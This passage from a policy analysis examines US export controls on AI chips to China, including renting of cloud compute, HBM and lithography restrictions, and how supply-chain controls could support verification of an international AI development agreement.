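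Renting could undo much of what the controls on production achieve. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimated that Chinese companies rent between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents of American computing power, probably near the low end. The upper bound is all the computing power that was available for rent worldwide after subtracting the needs of American AI laboratories. Even the low estimate is about 50% more than the 440,000 H100-equivalents that China would be denied by halving Huawei's output in 2026.

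King thinks renting could increase China's computing power by more than 60%, which implies that China owns about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. But ChinaTalk estimated the total in two ways, from China's supply of chips and from what its AI models need, and got about 2.8 million both times. If China owns that many, the same rentals would add about a quarter.

In December 2025 the Chinese internet company Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Nvidia B200s through a Japanese cloud company, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Those chips are equivalent to about 34,000 H100s, which is 45 times the limit that BIS adopted in November 2026. The Carnegie Endowment adds that many Chinese customers in south-east Asia have five- to seven-year contracts, so BIS's decisions on existing services will affect supply into the 2030s.

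Licensed sales could have an even larger effect. McGuire calculated that 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make itself in any year before 2028 or 2029. Actual sales were far lower, at roughly 80,000 in the best-documented quarter, but the calculation shows that one licensing decision about finished chips can cancel years of restrictions on tools.

One leak can also make another more useful. The dies that TSMC unknowingly made for Huawei would have been nearly useless for AI without memory, and Huawei's HBM stockpile would have been much less useful without the dies. Huawei got both because Washington restricted HBM more than two years after it restricted advanced chips. An earlier HBM rule would have limited the damage from the failure at TSMC.

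Controls reinforce each other when one blocks a workaround for another. Huawei's long-term workaround for the lithography ban is to stack two layers of processor circuits, a method it calls LogicFolding. The company aims to match the transistor density of a 1.4 nm process by 2031 using 5 nm-class layers. Huawei says its first stacked phone chip, from 2026, has 54% more transistors per square millimetre than its predecessor. The first Ascend accelerator with stacked circuits is due in 2030.

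Large chips will be much harder to stack than phone chips. Epoch AI calculates that if 70% of dies work at phone size, only 12% would work at 800 mm². A maker that joined two of these large dies without testing them first would get a working pair only 1–2% of the time. Machines that pick out tested dies and bond them one by one can avoid most of that waste.

The Dutch company Besi leads the market for those bonding machines, and American controls do not cover them. Chinese buyers accounted for 45% of Besi's sales in late 2025, up from about 27% earlier in the year, according to Epoch AI. A ban on the machines would deny China few accelerators in 2026, but over ten years it could keep the lithography ban effective for longer. Washington needs the Dutch government's help with both bans.

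### Slowing a rival for two years

Over two years, most of the computing power a government can deny China comes from abroad. The best targets are rented computing and finished chips, followed by HBM, because smuggled memory is quickly built into accelerators. Adding staff at BIS would limit China's computing power more in that time than a new agreement on etching tools, since smuggling and renting together probably give Chinese companies more computing power than Huawei produces in a year.

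Under a two-year plan, governments should give as little notice as possible, because they would have no time to recover from a stockpile like the one China built before the HBM rule.

Withdrawing service from advanced fabs is the only tool control that fits this period. It works to full effect only once, so a government may prefer to save it for a crisis. New restrictions on scanners would use up goodwill in the Netherlands and Japan and deny very few chips before 2029.

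### Slowing a rival for ten years

Over ten years, memory stops being a reliable limit. Epoch AI considered an optimistic case in which China processes 2 million memory wafers a month at the end of 2030 and uses 30% of them for HBM. Huawei could then make 12–18 million H100-equivalents a year, up to 20 times its 2026 output. That would still be 12–18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

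Huawei would also need enough processors from SMIC, so lithography becomes the most important control. Governments that want a ten-year delay should concentrate on immersion scanners, parts for Chinese-made scanners, and photoresist. They should also restrict advanced inspection tools and the bonding machines Huawei needs for stacking. These controls are diplomatically difficult, but China will need much longer to replace these products than to replace HBM.

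Controls on finished chips and on renting them are easier to relax on this timescale. In 2021, Khan originally proposed withholding the tools but selling chips to civilian buyers, so that China would stay dependent on imports. A government can stop chip sales within months, but it cannot take back a scanner once it has been delivered. The plan's weakness is that every chip sold in the meantime helps China train better models, which matters a great deal if the most important advances come early in the decade.

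### Keeping an agreement verifiable

An agreement to limit AI needs different controls, because its members have to know where chips are and what they are doing. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, asks how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI even if they later wanted to. The paper, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, describes an agreement with these main parts:

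- Governments ban training runs above a set amount of computing.
- They move all large clusters of AI chips into data centres that inspectors can monitor.
- They track chip production so that new chips go only to those data centres.
- They restrict research that would make the limit on training useless.

Barnett thinks the narrow supply chain would help such an agreement. A few fabs make almost all advanced AI chips, and a few companies supply their EUV machines and HBM, so inspectors would have few places to watch. Tracking new chips at the factory is also much easier than finding chips that have already been sold. He therefore wants export controls to keep chipmaking tools from spreading to more countries, or at least to limit them to places likely to accept inspections.

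*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) also favours tracking chips over searching for secret data centres, because developers may learn to train one model across many small sites, which would be hard to find. Inspectors would first locate the chips, either through governments' declarations and site visits or by monitoring the fabs. They would then count the chips in each data centre and install cameras to check that none leave. This could begin with existing technology, but every government involved would have to let the inspectors in.

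Inspectors could use the smallest-input formula to check the declarations. In a hypothetical case, a country declares 100,000 new accelerators with eight HBM stacks each, but the memory makers' records show that it received 1 million stacks. That leaves 200,000 stacks unaccounted for, enough for 25,000 hidden accelerators. This check is practical because there are only three large HBM makers, but it would miss chips that use ordinary memory.

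The chip count has to be very accurate. Barnett says training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips. If 1% of Nvidia's 2026 output went missing, that would be 59,000 chips, each equal on average to almost four H100s. A leak of that size might cause an agreement to fail, although a control meant to slow a rival can still work despite it.

Better training methods make the task harder every year. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year. Even at the lowest rate, a model that takes 10,000 chips now would take about 1,100 after two years and 41 after five. Supply-chain controls can therefore support an agreement for only a few years unless research is also limited.

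This purpose can reverse the choice between renting and selling. For a government trying to slow China, a Chinese company that rents Blackwells in Malaysia is getting round the rules. But Barnett would encourage remote access and put limits on direct sales to small buyers, because renting keeps the chips in large data centres that inspectors can find. A smuggled chip also harms an agreement more than a licensed one does, even if both go to the same company, because nobody has a record of it.

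Treaty proposals also rely on technology inside the chip. Ansari (2026) surveys them in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. One would register chips and build in a cap on how much computing they can do. Another, a "Secure Chips Agreement", would follow the model of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The mechanisms a treaty would need most, such as a tamper-resistant counter of a chip's calculations, are the least developed. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years for the new chips to spread widely enough.

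If work started now, that would take until some time between 2032 and 2034. AI Futures Project expects Chinese immersion machines to make 7 nm chips on a large commercial scale between 2032 and 2038. Chip-monitoring technology might therefore become common only when the supply chain starts to split. Inspections and factory records are a safer basis for an early agreement, with on-chip mechanisms added later.

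Slowing a rival can still help an agreement. Scher and Thiergart point out that export controls reduce the number of governments that must take part. If the controls and good security preserved the American lead, the US government could restrain the most advanced AI through domestic law for a time, without a treaty. But a rival that has spent years under export controls may be less willing to let American inspectors into its data centres.

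### Does denial pay for a second supply chain?

Export controls may create the rival supply chain they are meant to prevent. *High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race*, a letter published by the online education company DeepLearning.AI, argues that American restrictions led China to sharply increase its chip research and investment, and that this effort is starting to produce results. According to the letter, Beijing's order to its technology companies to stop buying Nvidia chips is a sign that China can now manage without them.

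Some financial analysts also expect rapid progress. Forkast reports that Bernstein forecasts Chinese companies will supply 55% of China's AI chip market by 2027, and that capacity will exceed demand in 2028. GMT8 Press' *China's wafer foundry capacity and chip supply will meet core sovereignty needs* reports that Morgan Stanley expects Chinese supply to meet the country's core needs around 2028.

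These forecasts are weaker evidence about the controls than they seem. Chinese companies' market share rises whenever imports fall, even if the companies make no more chips. "Core needs" are also less than what Chinese AI companies would buy if they could. Chinese chipmakers' prospects look much weaker next to Nvidia's. Epoch AI estimates that with only Chinese-made HBM, Huawei would make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output that year. McGuire expects the performance gap between the two companies' best chips to grow from 5 times in late 2025 to 17 times by late 2027.

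China was already trying to build its own supply chain before the controls, but they led Chinese fabs to buy more from domestic toolmakers, which probably brought a complete domestic chain forward by some years. A government trying to stay ahead can reasonably accept that in exchange for a large lead in the meantime. That tradeoff is harder to justify for weak controls, which push Chinese fabs towards domestic tools while still letting them buy most of what they need from foreign suppliers.

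The objection is stronger when the controls are meant to prepare for an agreement. One million H100-equivalents is small next to Nvidia's output but enough for 10 to 100 training clusters of the size Barnett describes. American, Dutch and Japanese controls would give inspectors no access to a Chinese fab that uses Chinese machines, so inspectors could enter only with Beijing's consent.

Even with a second supply chain, an agreement would be possible if China joined it. Barnett thinks the United States and China could build the agreement together and each bring in its allies. China's advanced fabs are few, large and hard to hide, so inspectors could monitor them much as they would TSMC's. The greater danger would come later, if Chinese companies sold scanners and complete chip factories to countries outside the agreement, because only Beijing could stop those sales.
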